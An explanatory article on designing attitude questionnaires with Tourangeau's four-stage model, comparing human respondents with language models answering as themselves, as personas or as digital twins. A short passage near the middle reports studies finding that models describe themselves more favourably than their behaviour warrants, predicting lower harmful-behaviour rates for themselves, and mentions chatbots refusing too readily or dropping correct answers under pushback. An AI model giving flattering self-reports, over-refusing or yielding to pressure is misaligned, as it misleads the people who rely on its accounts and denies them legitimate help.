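# Designing attitude questionnaires for people and language models with Tourangeau's four-stage model

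## The four-stage model of answering a survey question

Opinion surveys measure attitudes, which are people's favourable or unfavourable evaluations of something, such as a policy. The surveys consist of items, which are single questions or statements with a set of answer options. The four-stage model, which the psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed in 1984, describes how a person answers an item. The stages are comprehension of the question, retrieval of relevant material from memory, judgment, and response. Survey researchers use the model mainly to find out where answers go wrong. Researchers have recently also begun giving attitude items to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes to learn what views the systems express and sometimes to substitute for human respondents. Tourangeau did not design the four-stage model for that use, and how far it applies to language models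 is debatable.

### From question to recorded number

The item "On a scale from 1 to 10, how much do you support public surveillance cameras?" is a rough draft, and its faults appear as soon as somebody tries to answer it. A hypothetical respondent, Dana, hears it from a telephone interviewer halfway through a survey on crime and local services.

Dana first has to decide what the question is about. "Public surveillance cameras" might mean police cameras in the street, cameras in stations and shops, or any camera pointed at a public place, with or without facial recognition. The interviewer has just asked about street crime, so Dana thinks of police cameras, and nobody tells her whether that is right.

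Dana then recalls that someone stole her bicycle last year and a camera caught the thief. She also remembers reading about a man whom the police arrested because software confused his face with someone else's, and that she feels safer on a station platform at night when she can see a camera. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use the word "consideration" for a reason to favour one side of an issue, and the term can easily include memories and feelings that incline a person to one side. Dana has other considerations that do not come to mind now, such as a petition she signed years ago against cameras that read number plates.

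Her three considerations disagree, so she has to form a judgment. As Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe this step, a person places each belief on a scale of favourability, gives it a weight, and combines the results by some rule such as averaging. They took the idea from the psychologist Norman Anderson. With *s* for the favourability of a consideration and *w* for its weight, the judgment *J* is

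*J* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

Suppose favourability runs from −5 to +5. The bicycle scores +4 with a weight of 3, the wrongful arrest −3 with a weight of 2, and the station platform +2 with a weight of 1. The weighted average is (12 − 6 + 2)/6, or about 1.3, which is mildly favourable. The formula only describes how these considerations might combine; Dana doesn't actually calculate an average.

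Dana still has to turn her mild leaning into a number, a step that survey researchers call mapping. The interviewer has not said what 1 and 10 stand for. Dana assumes that 1 means complete opposition and 10 complete support, which puts her judgment just below 7. If she had forgotten the wrongful arrest, it would have been close to 9. Before she answers, she remembers telling the interviewer ten minutes earlier that privacy matters a great deal to her. A 7 might sound inconsistent, so she says 6. Changing an answer before giving it, to look consistent or respectable, is called editing. The interviewer records only the 6, so the data file doesn't show that Dana thought about the bicycle and the arrest, or that she considered answering 7.

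### What the model replaced

For a long time, opinion researchers used a simpler model. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman describe it as the assumption that citizens already hold reasonably well-formed attitudes and that surveys passively measure them. On that view, Dana already has a level of support for cameras, and a competent interviewer records it.

Repeated interviews made this hard to believe. In a 1980 American panel study, interviewers asked the same people the same questions six months apart, and only 45% to 55% of respondents gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful attitude on such issues and politely pick an option almost at random. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, and that vague survey questions add measurement error.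 Zaller and Feldman considered both explanations inadequate. The "error" often made up half or more of the variation in answers, and nobody had explained what produced it. Random error also doesn't explain how earlier questions can shift a whole sample's answers in one direction.

Tourangeau analysed the respondent's task, setting out the four operations in one of the papers by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues in *Background Papers*, an appendix to the 1984 volume from a seminar on cognitive science and survey methods. His main example was a factual question, whether the respondent had seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One respondent may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last. Another may remember two similar visits as one, a third may misjudge the date of a visit, and a fourth may leave out an embarrassing one. All four would give wrong answers, and each error would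 need a different remedy. Tourangeau was more tentative about attitude questions, remarking that "very little is known about how we answer them". He suggested that people without a settled view sample the one or two things they happen to remember, perhaps a cliché, work out what these imply, and combine them.

Four years later he and Kenneth Rasinski turned that suggestion into a general account of attitude questions. They treated an attitude as a network of linked beliefs in long-term memory, using "belief" loosely to include experiences, images and feelings. They described retrieval as a kind of sampling from this network that favours the beliefs that are easiest to recall over those that matter most. A person's answers can therefore vary while the attitude stays the same, because each interview draws a different sample. This variation is at least one source of the unexplained "error".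 They also argued that earlier items can influence each of the four stages, producing what survey researchers call context effects.

In 2000 Tourangeau, Rasinski and the cognitive psychologist Lance Rips published a book-length version, which also covers dates, frequencies and sensitive topics. Much research on how people answer questionnaires still follows that version, according to *Cognition in surveys*, a conference session outline from the European Survey Research Association.

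Researchers disagree about whether people have stable attitudes for a survey to measure. Schwarz and Bohner (2001) describe the range of positions in *The Construction of Attitudes*. Some researchers keep the stable attitude and treat shifting answers as error. Others hold that people construct an evaluation when asked, from whatever is accessible, and that there may be nothing further to measure. Tourangeau's position is in between, since he holds that people draw a varying sample from a stable store in memory. Zaller and Feldman are closer to the second group and argue that most survey choices do not reflect anything that deserves to be called a true attitude. Schwarz and Bohner add that conclusive tests are surprisingly hard to design, because each position fits the data with a few plausible assumptions. A questionnaire writer does not have to settle the question. If the first view is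 right, the writer still has error to reduce, and on the other views Dana's number depends on what the item and its surroundings bring to mind.

### Where people depart from the sequence

Respondents do not always go through the four stages in order. In their 1984 papers, Tourangeau and colleagues noted that a respondent may choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question, or decide to refuse without searching memory. The stages can also overlap. Schwarz and Bohner observe that people stop searching memory once they have enough to feel sufficiently sure of a judgment, so judgment begins during retrieval. Respondents also use the answer options, which belong to the last stage, to work out what the question means, which is the task of the first. A listener who has settled on one meaning of a question may later revise it if it leads to an implausible conclusion.

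Some people barely use the middle stages. A civil liberties campaigner who has argued against cameras for ten years can retrieve a ready-made verdict instead of assembling considerations. Tourangeau and Rasinski explicitly allow for this. A respondent with a negative summary evaluation of abortion can endorse "Personally, I'm against abortion" without any weighing. The campaigner's answer of 1 looks the same in the data as a 1 that someone else works out during the telephone interview, but the campaigner would probably be more likely to give the same answer if the interviewer called again.

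Other respondents skip the work because they do not care to do it. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, calls this satisficing, a term he borrowed from Herbert Simon for settling on something good enough. A respondent who carries out all four stages thoroughly is optimizing. In weak satisficing the respondent still goes through all four but carelessly, with a shallower search and a less precise choice of answer. In strong satisficing retrieval and judgment drop out altogether: the respondent takes in the question superficially and picks an answer that looks defensible, such as the middle of the scale, agreement with whatever the interviewer has just asserted, or "don't know". These are regions on a continuum, and Krosnick names three conditions that push people along it: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. If the camera item came fortieth, with Dana's dinner on the stove,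 she might say 5 because 5 sounds like the middle. (It is not quite; the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5.)

Even when people do go through the stages, it isn't possible to tell from a wrong answer alone which stage caused the error. For example, more Americans tell interviewers that they voted than did vote, and at least part of this overreporting seems to come from errors in retrieval. Krosnick describes an experiment in which Robert Belli and colleagues warned respondents that memories of different elections are easy to confuse and asked them to think carefully, and overreporting fell significantly. Researchers had long attributed overreporting to the response stage, believing that people edited their answers because they were ashamed to admit staying at home.

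Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concedes that the cognitive approach neglected motivational and social sources of error. He considers satisficing theory and the study of interviews as conversations useful supplements to it. The concession is fair, although Tourangeau and Rasinski had said in 1988 that uninterested respondents under time pressure answer superficially, and had included social pressure in the editing stage. Motivation determines how much of every stage respondents carry out, so it cannot simply be added as a fifth stage. Respondents are also influenced by their idea of what the interviewer wants from the first word of the question.

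### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) explains that at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs nearly always agree, while higher temperatures make the choice partly random. Developers usually train the network further on human raters' preferences, which also affects how it answers opinion questions.

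Researchers can read an answer directly from the probabilities. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the standard procedure, which is to take the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answer options, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that after the camera item a language model gives "7" a probability of 0.30, "6" 0.20 and "8" 0.10, with the other 0.40 on words that might open a sentence. After rescaling, the three probabilities become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. This produces a spread of answers, whereas Dana gave only one. Researchers can also let the language model write its reply and then pick out the number. If it writes out some reasoning first, the number depends partly on that reasoning.

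The meaning of the number depends on the role that the prompt sets up. If the prompt contains the camera item but no character to play, the number is the model's own answer, and there is no human answer it should match. If the prompt describes a person, such as a centrist 45-year-old shopkeeper in Marseille, the number is a persona answer, and the natural standard is what people of that description say. In individual prediction, the prompt contains one real person's earlier statements, and the standard is that person's actual answer.

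Researchers often call a language model in this last role a digital twin. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), the prompt gives a respondent's past survey answers, or a profile drawn from them, followed by new questions of the form "Would you support or oppose...", which the language model is asked to answer as that person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) draws on Twin-2K-500, a collection with 500 questions to learn from and 88 to predict for each of more than two thousand people. *HugAgent* (2025) is a broadly similar benchmark for beliefs about healthcare, surveillance and zoning.

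Language models given a persona predict an individual's answers poorly, even when the persona comes from that person's real data. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents to two 2025 language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the actual respondent. Respondents' own answers correlated only 0.44 with that average, because people with the same profile differ from one another. If asked to answer as Dana, these models would mostly have given the typical answer for someone with Dana's profile. Running the same prompt again did little to restore the variety found among real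 people.

### Whether the stages apply to a language model

An obvious objection to applying the four-stage model to language models is that its terms describe human cognition. A network that computes token probabilities did not own a bicycle, remember losing it and weigh that memory against another, as Dana did, and it has no other plans that would tempt it to satisfice. Suchecki and Florès observe that studies of artificial respondents usually carry the human account over without saying so. Lin calls this mistake "mechanistic substitution", in which the interpretation of the score presupposes one process but a different process generates the output. Changing the respondent changes what the score could mean, so a questionnaire that works for people does not stay valid just because a language model can fill it in plausibly.

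A language model's success at matching human answers does not refute the objection. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with much simpler programs that rely only on how similar questions are in meaning, and the language models did not always do better. The test used English questions in one specialised domain, so it does not show how often this happens. Computing a similarity score does not involve recalling experiences or weighing reasons, so if it can get a fair share of survey answers right, correct answers are weak evidence that anything like the four stages took place.

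The four-stage model can still be used to classify errors, even if it doesn't describe how a respondent produces an answer. An answer to the camera item can be off because it rests on the wrong sense of "cameras", leaves out relevant material, gives some of that material too much weight, or uses a number that does not fit the scale. A researcher can test for each error by changing the prompt and observing the output.

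| Stage | What might go wrong with Dana | What a researcher can vary for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | She thinks only of police cameras | Name the kind of camera, or reword the item without changing its sense |
| Retrieval | The petition does not come to mind | Add or remove one relevant fact in the prompt |
| Judgment | One vivid theft outweighs everything else | Supply the same arguments in another order |
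| Response | She guesses what 10 means, then shades 7 down to 6 | Reverse the scale or label its points differently |

Some researchers already work this way. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) uses satisficing as a framework for language models that label texts, on the grounds that both people and models can produce adequate-looking answers without deep engagement. It also borrows a remedy from survey design, shuffling the answer options. None of this requires claiming that the software gets tired or understands anything. Suchecki and Florès write that artificial respondents answer as if they applied a simple rule to a few cues in the persona, but decline to say that the networks contain such a rule.

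This weaker reading is defensible, but one drawback is that it explains less. If adding a sentence about wrongful arrests lowers a language model's answer from 7 to 5, the researcher learns that the output is sensitive to the sentence, but not that the model "considered" wrongful arrests in the sense that Dana did. With people, researchers can get at least some further evidence, for instance by asking them to think aloud as they answer.

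The four-stage model is also less useful for predicting how language models will answer. Satisficing theory implies that people who are tired or out of their depth will tend to agree with whatever an interviewer asserts, a habit known as acquiescence. The theory implies nothing comparable for language models, and their answers do not consistently follow the human pattern. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that a yes/no format changed the answers significantly across models, tasks and languages, but that answers in English leaned towards "no". Lin cites work in which language models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some language models have a strong bias towards "yes" and others towards "no", which could explain the conflicting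 results. The list of stages therefore gives researchers a reason to check the answer format, but no way to predict which way the answers will move.

The list is also incomplete because it was designed with people in mind. It omits temperature settings, unannounced updates to a company's software between two rounds of data collection, and questionnaires that were already in the training text. Even if a language model passes every check in the table, consistently answering 6 however the researcher words the item and labels the scale, the researcher still wouldn't know whether that 6 measures the same thing as Dana's.

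## Comprehension: what the question is taken to mean

Comparing Dana's 6 with a language model's 6 makes little sense if they answer different questions. To understand an item, a respondent has to parse the sentence, work out what its terms refer to, decide which issue it raises and infer what the asker wants to know. People do most of this at once and without noticing, but any part can go wrong even when the rest goes well.

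### Grammar and reference

Grammar causes trouble when a sentence has two possible structures or its clauses are too tangled to parse. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *Respondents' Understanding of Survey Questions*, give an example from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Respondents had to agree or disagree that "Given the world situation, the government protects too many documents" by making them secret. This could mean that the world situation leads the government to keep too many documents secret, or that it keeps too many secret even allowing for the world situation. Someone who thinks the secrecy is excessive but unrelated to world affairs would disagree with the first reading and agree with the second.

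The phrase "public surveillance cameras" in the draft camera item has a similar fault. It can mean cameras that watch the public, including a shop's, or only surveillance cameras that a public body runs.

Even a sentence with only one possible structure can leave it unclear what its terms cover. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) describes a 1997 experiment by Schober and Conrad in which people had to say whether somebody with a receipt for a floor lamp had bought household furniture. The right answer was no, because the official American definition classes floor lamps as lighting. Respondents did much better on such cases when interviewers could explain the terms than when interviewers could only read out the script. With an end table, which is plainly furniture, nearly everyone was right either way.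 The difficulty is in deciding whether "furniture" includes a floor lamp. A doorbell camera that also films the pavement raises the same difficulty for the camera item.

Answers to opinion questions can't be checked against records, so Hubbard and colleagues tested comprehension indirectly. At the end of a 2011 telephone survey about the American economy, interviewers repeated ten earlier questions to 490 people. They kept to the script again with about half of these people and could explain the terms to the rest. Respondents changed 19.7% of their opinion answers under the script and 27.8% when interviewers could explain. The researchers interpret the extra changes as corrected misunderstandings. An earlier study of factual questions supports this inference. In that study, people who could get explanations were much more likely to base a "yes" on purchases that counted (95% against 57%).

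Most of the gain came from explaining the answer options, such as "extremely risky": 40% of answers changed with explanations and 23% without. Explaining a term in the question itself, such as "drowsy driving", made little difference (20% against 17%), and that difference could be chance. This suggests that a definition will sometimes change fewer answers than its author expects, but an experiment with only five opinion questions is not a good reason to leave an item's topic undefined.

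### Which issue the item is about

When a topic is unfamiliar, respondents may not know what issue the question concerns, so they look for clues nearby. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the obscure Monetary Control Bill, then before Congress. Most said they didn't know, but among those who gave an opinion, the people most concerned about inflation tended to favour it. Schuman and Presser concluded that some respondents had taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure.

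Tourangeau and Rasinski tested this explanation in 1986 with three versions of a questionnaire. In the first, a block of inflation questions came immediately before the question about the bill. In the second, the same inflation questions were scattered earlier in the questionnaire. In the third, only neutral questions came before the question about the bill.

| What came before the item | Favour | Oppose | Don't know |
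|---|---|---|---|
| Block of inflation items | 27.5% | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| Scattered inflation items | 8.8% | 20.0% | 71.2% |
| Neutral items | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

Of the people who gave an opinion, 61% favoured the bill after the block, compared with 31% after the scattered items and 33% after the neutral ones. The percentages fit groups as small as 80 people, in which the difference between 8.8% and 12.5% would be three respondents, so it is better not to interpret that difference. Respondents apparently assume that a question belongs with the ones before it when those form a run on one topic, but not when the same questions are spread through the questionnaire.

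In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, clearer wording of the item removed the effect of the block. This is the best evidence that the block affected how people understood the item. If the inflation items had worked by reminding people of reasons to favour the bill, clearer wording would probably not have removed their effect.

Most people have heard of surveillance cameras, so the camera item is less exposed to this problem than the bill was. But it doesn't say who runs the cameras or what they are for. Dana heard it after questions on street crime and thought of the police. After questions about protest marches, she might have thought of a government watching its opponents. A language model's input includes the same clues if a researcher puts the whole questionnaire into one prompt.

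### What the asker wants to know

Respondents also expect, as they would in ordinary conversation, that people won't ask for something they have just been told. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as following unspoken rules of this kind, and Tourangeau and Rasinski use his account to explain a result that Norman Bradburn reported in 1982. Fewer people called themselves "very happy" overall when that question followed one about the happiness of their marriage than when it came first. Respondents who had just described their marriage seem to have taken the general question to mean "Aside from your marriage, how happy are you?" and so left out something that was going well.

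On this account, answers to the general question would have risen if the marriages respondents left out had been mostly unhappy. Something similar happened in a variant about driving, where people who had just rated young people's driving, mostly badly, rated driving in general less negatively.

Schuman and Presser observed that the marital effect does not always replicate. On the related question of life satisfaction, the blog Replication Index cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, which found only a small effect of earlier items and no consistent pattern across studies. One possible reason, Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest, is that a general question after a long series of specific ones sounds like a request for a summary, so respondents include their marriage in the answer. A questionnaire writer who cannot predict whether respondents will leave out or include their marriage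 can ask the general question first, or state what it includes.

If a question about cameras in stations came just before the camera item, Dana might leave out the station platform, one of her two reasons in favour. With the weights she gave her considerations, this would only lower her judgment from 1.3 to 1.2. The ambiguity of "support" could matter much more. It might mean being content with the cameras that exist or wanting more of them, so somebody who thinks there are already enough could honestly answer 9 or 2.

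### "You" and "your neighbourhood"

For a language model, some words in an item may refer to nothing. When Dana hears "your neighbourhood", she thinks of a few streets. A language model with no persona has no neighbourhood, so a number it gives for safety there doesn't describe any place. In a persona answer, "you" is the person in the description, but a description that gives only age, job and city doesn't specify the neighbourhood. In individual prediction, the words refer to a real person's neighbourhood, so the prompt needs to contain enough information about it.

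Even when questions apply to language models, the answers may not match the models' behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers to related items were highly consistent with one another but had almost no relation to how 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

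Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, varied the word "you". They asked language models to predict how often "you" would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". When the prompt included the exact test questions, predictions about "you" correlated 0.24 with the model's own measured behaviour, and predictions about AI agents in general correlated 0.28 with it. Larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at describing themselves in particular. The one reliable difference was that, for harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

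Both studies are about behaviour, which researchers can measure, but they cannot check in the same way whether a language model "supports" cameras. Still, if "you" does little except make the answers more flattering even when the model's behaviour is on record, it is hard to see why the word would make a question about a policy refer to the model's own view.

### When the questionnaire is already familiar

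Dana has probably never studied a psychologist's personality scale. A language model's training text may well include the scale, its scoring key and hundreds of articles about it. When the model is given a statement about forgiving others, its output may then depend on the statement being part of an agreeableness scale, whereas a person would respond only to the statement itself.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 language models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morality. When the researchers blanked out an item's key word, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models were also very good at naming the trait or value that an item measures, with an average F1 score of 0.94 (the maximum is 1, and both missed and false identifications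 lower the score). Many could also produce a target score on request. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 of a point on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

Han and colleagues treat all of this as evidence that the tests had leaked into the training text, but some of it has a simpler explanation. Anyone who reads English can guess that "has a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness, and can score high on request by choosing the right end of the scale. When the models had to reproduce items from the questionnaire's name and the item number, their versions were on average no closer to the real wording than a bare definition of the trait was (a similarity of 0.31 against 0.32), though GPT-5, at 0.56, seems to have remembered a good deal. A questionnaire writer can stop a model from relying on its memory of an item by rewording it, but the model can still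 guess the trait if the new item contains the same giveaway word.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked at giveaway words more directly in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They profiled the values and personality of eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families in two ways. The first profile came from each model's ratings on standard questionnaires. The second came from the probabilities each model assigned to five prepared replies to each of 104 real queries, many of them requests for advice. Ratings by 681 people had established which replies went with which values and traits.

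Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits in much the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. The models did not write the replies, so this is not a comparison with what they would freely say to a user. The gap is still large, and people's questionnaire profiles did help to predict which of the same replies they identified with.

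To test recognition, Song and colleagues gave the models an item and a definition and asked whether the item measured what the definition described. Seven models (the eighth returned too many blanks) had average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83 on the four questionnaires, and 0.09 on the queries with their replies. They then rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. In the personality questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings before the rewriting and 24% after, and the figure fell in all eight models. In the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, though three models showed no fall. At least some of what looks like a stable personality therefore probably comes from cues about which items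 go together.

Such cues may also make persona answers look better than they are. When the researchers told the models to answer as, say, an elderly or right-wing person, the questionnaire ratings mostly shifted in the direction that European survey data show for such people, but the probabilities of the replies did not.

Researchers can't hide the subject of an item about cameras, and they shouldn't try, because that would bring back the problem of the Monetary Control Bill. They can avoid sentences from published privacy scales, and phrases such as "Big Brother" that signal which kind of person gives which answer. Famous opinion items, such as those of the World Values Survey, probably carry the same risk, which researchers can test by rewording them. New wording has limits, though. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares language models with a Lithuanian workplace sample of 263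 people, notes that a model trained on the English literature about a scale may apply that knowledge to Lithuanian items it has never seen.

### Rewriting the camera item

The item has to specify the policy, including whether the cameras recognise faces. Dana's memory of the wrongful arrest counts against cameras only if they do. If the item rules out facial recognition, she has no reason to weigh the arrest, and her judgment rises as much as if she had forgotten it, although her attitude has not changed. Facial recognition needs its own item, because a person who wants one policy without the other could not answer a combined item accurately with one number.

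Interviewers could leave the definition out and explain it to anyone who seemed confused. But respondents rarely ask for explanations even when interviewers encourage them to, and the language model would be answering different words from those that Dana heard. It is better to put the definition in the item and keep it short. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, gave definitions of terms such as "watching television" to people in a web survey. The definitions brought answers closer to the intended meaning. Respondents stayed on the page long enough to read a dense paragraph only 29% of the time, however, against 65% for a few short bullet points. (Short text takes less time to read, so the measure itself produces part of that difference.)

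Questionnaires should avoid "your neighbourhood" and "your city" for both people and language models. If a researcher replaces these phrases only for the model, a difference in the answers might come from the wording. Both groups could be asked about an invented city, but people probably care more about their own streets. "You" is harder to replace, because asking how much someone supports a policy is different from asking how much support it deserves. The researcher can keep "you" for both groups, but should not assume that it refers to anything when the model gives its own answer.

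With these changes, the item becomes:

> The police in a city of half a million people run video cameras that record its main streets and squares day and night. The cameras do not use facial recognition. On a scale from 1 to 10, how much do you support the police running these cameras?

This version excludes shop and doorbell cameras, and it is about an existing arrangement, so nobody has to guess whether "support" means wanting more cameras. It isn't perfectly neutral, because the second sentence may make people think of facial recognition when they otherwise wouldn't have. That seems acceptable, since it lets them know what they are rating. The ends of the scale still have no labels.

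Researchers often pretest a question by asking some respondents to restate it in their own words, which will show whether they noticed the second sentence. A language model can paraphrase the question too, preferably in a separate run so that the paraphrase does not affect the rating. The paraphrase is only weak evidence of how the model arrived at its rating, because a model may restate the sentence about facial recognition perfectly and still give the same rating without it. The researcher should therefore also test the question with that sentence deleted.

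## Retrieval: which beliefs and experiences come to mind

The revised item specifies which cameras it is about, but two people who understand it the same way, or one person on two different days, can still think of different things before answering. With the wrongful arrest no longer relevant, Dana's memories of the bicycle thief and the station platform would put her answer near 9. If she had also remembered the petition she once signed against number-plate cameras, and if it scored −4 with a weight of 2, the averaging described earlier would have put her answer near 6.

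### Accessibility and priming

Retrieval favours whatever is easiest to recall. Tourangeau and Rasinski list six things that affect how accessible an idea is: how recently the person has used it, how often she has used it, whether she expects to need it, whether it bears on her current goal, whether something in the situation makes it stand out, and how it connects with other ideas. Most of these may be unrelated to how strongly she holds the belief.

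A questionnaire writer has the most control over recency. According to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, which reports a telephone survey on abortion, welfare and other issues, earlier questions on related topics affect which beliefs are most accessible. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a network of beliefs in which using one idea automatically activates its neighbours, an effect psychologists call priming. For example, people who have just considered whether a memorised list included any fruit are quicker to say whether it included "apple". Questions about street crime could make it easier for Dana to recall the theft of her bicycle, and questions about privacy could do the same for the petition, without her noticing.

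### The abortion and welfare experiments

In 1986 Tourangeau and Rasinski tested whether priming could change answers about legal abortion. One group first answered four items on women's rights, another four items on traditional values, and a third neutral items. The researchers scattered these items among unrelated questions to hide their connection with abortion. Support for legal abortion was highest after the women's-rights items, lowest after the traditional-values items, and in between after the neutral ones. A parallel experiment on welfare spending gave similar results. The 1988 article reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

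People who support legal abortion tend to connect it with women's rights, and opponents mostly don't. Thinking about women's rights can therefore bring to mind reasons for legal abortion but not reasons against it.

Earlier questions should have this effect only on people with mixed views. A committed supporter will think of the reasons in favour anyway, and a committed opponent has none to bring to mind. Somebody who retrieves a ready-made verdict, like the civil liberties campaigner, should also be unaffected. Tourangeau and Rasinski also expected earlier questions to have less influence on people who know or care a lot about an issue. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, a 1989 study of 1,174 respondents and six issues, supports the prediction about mixed views but complicates the one about caring. Earlier questions had larger effects on people whose beliefs about the issue were both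 mixed and important to them. If Dana is torn about cameras, caring about them may therefore not protect her from the influence of earlier questions.

The items influenced answers about abortion more when they were scattered than when they were in a block, the reverse of the result for the Monetary Control Bill. That is one reason to think the abortion result came from retrieval. Another is that abortion is a familiar issue, so respondents did not need clues about what the question meant. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people who notice why something has come to mind may decide to disregard it. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had similarly found that people judged their lives partly by their current mood, which depended on the weather, but that the effect disappeared when interviewers first drew attention to the weather.

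A conspicuous block of questions sometimes has the opposite of the expected effect. In another of Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiments, respondents answered a series of questions about the government's responsibility to provide services such as hospitals and roads. These questions reduced support for welfare spending, but only when they came immediately before the welfare question. Respondents may have rejected the thoughts that the block prompted and overcorrected. Or they may have compared welfare with hospitals and found it less deserving, which would be an effect on judgment. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

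Related items may affect answers whether they appear in a block or at a distance from the target question. The account that *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* supports predicts the largest effects when the earlier items are close to the target question. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a related item can be close without being conspicuous, but it makes spacing an unreliable remedy. Asking people to think harder is also unreliable, since they may only recall more beliefs of the kind that the earlier items primed.

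### What a language model has in place of memory

A language model has no past experiences to search, but its training and the text it is given partly fill the role that memory plays for Dana. A researcher cannot read off what the network absorbed about cameras from its training text, or change it between two items. The text that the network processes when it answers consists of the prompt, including any instructions a developer has placed before the conversation, earlier questions and answers from the same conversation, and any persona or interview transcript the researcher supplies.

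This makes the model easier to study than Dana in one respect, because a researcher can save the model's whole input, while nobody can list what Dana had in mind. But a sentence in the input may not have affected the answer, so the researcher has to remove it and ask the question again to find out.

A model answering as itself has no experiences to recall when asked a question such as "Has a camera ever helped you after a crime?" If it replies with a story about a stolen bicycle, the story is fiction, and a plain "no" doesn't mean what it would mean from a person who has lived for forty years without needing a camera. When the model answers as a persona, any theft it reports is invented unless the persona's description mentions one. When it predicts a particular person's answer, there is a right answer, but the model can only guess unless the person's earlier statements contain it.

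An interview transcript can supply some of what is missing. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) gave three chatbots interview transcripts as context for answering 15 items about exercise. The average correlation between the chatbots' answers and people's answers ranged from 0.5 to 0.73, depending on the chatbot and the prompt. Errors were larger for three items, about feeling ashamed after missing a session, feeling like a failure, and getting restless without exercise. Perhaps people don't volunteer such feelings in an interview, which would leave the chatbots with little relevant information. HugAgent, discussed in its own section below, also tests the effect of giving a model more context about a person.

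### When the persona decides the answer

A short description of a person creates a different problem, because the model may rely on it too heavily. Suchecki and Florès tried to find out why their personas predicted individuals so poorly. Each persona listed 31 attributes of a real respondent: their country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 personal values, such as how much they care about nature. The models received each question in a separate call, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

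Suchecki and Florès then used the same statistical method to predict both people's and the models' answers from the 31 attributes. They expressed the results in units of the variance of people's answers, so 1 equals all the variation among real respondents.

| Source of the answers | Variation the attributes predict | Variation left over |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 |
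| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The persona produced two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as the same attributes explained in people's answers. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Noise in the human answers could explain part of the gap, but it could explain the whole gap for GPT-5-mini only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. Running GPT-5-mini repeatedly on the same persona added only 12% as much variation as the attributes leave unexplained in people's answers.

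The models relied most on attributes that were close in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% in Gemini's. Among people it accounted for 25%, and the country they lived in mattered more. This looks a little like accessibility, since one closely related idea outweighs the others, but a person's answer also reflects much that isn't on the list of attributes, and the model has nothing to use in its place.

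Suchecki and Florès tested whether the attributes drove the answers by removing the three most influential ones for each question from 1,000 personas and running GPT-5-mini again. About half of the variation that the persona had explained disappeared. The remaining attributes made up for only 14% to 19% of the loss. The list of values always came directly before the question, so some of its influence may be due to its position.

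For the camera item, a persona containing "privacy matters a great deal to her" could largely determine the answer. Dana said this, and it lowered her answer from 7 to 6, but a model given the same statement might answer much lower. Researchers should therefore choose the persona's attributes before seeing any results, and run the item with and without the attribute closest to its subject.

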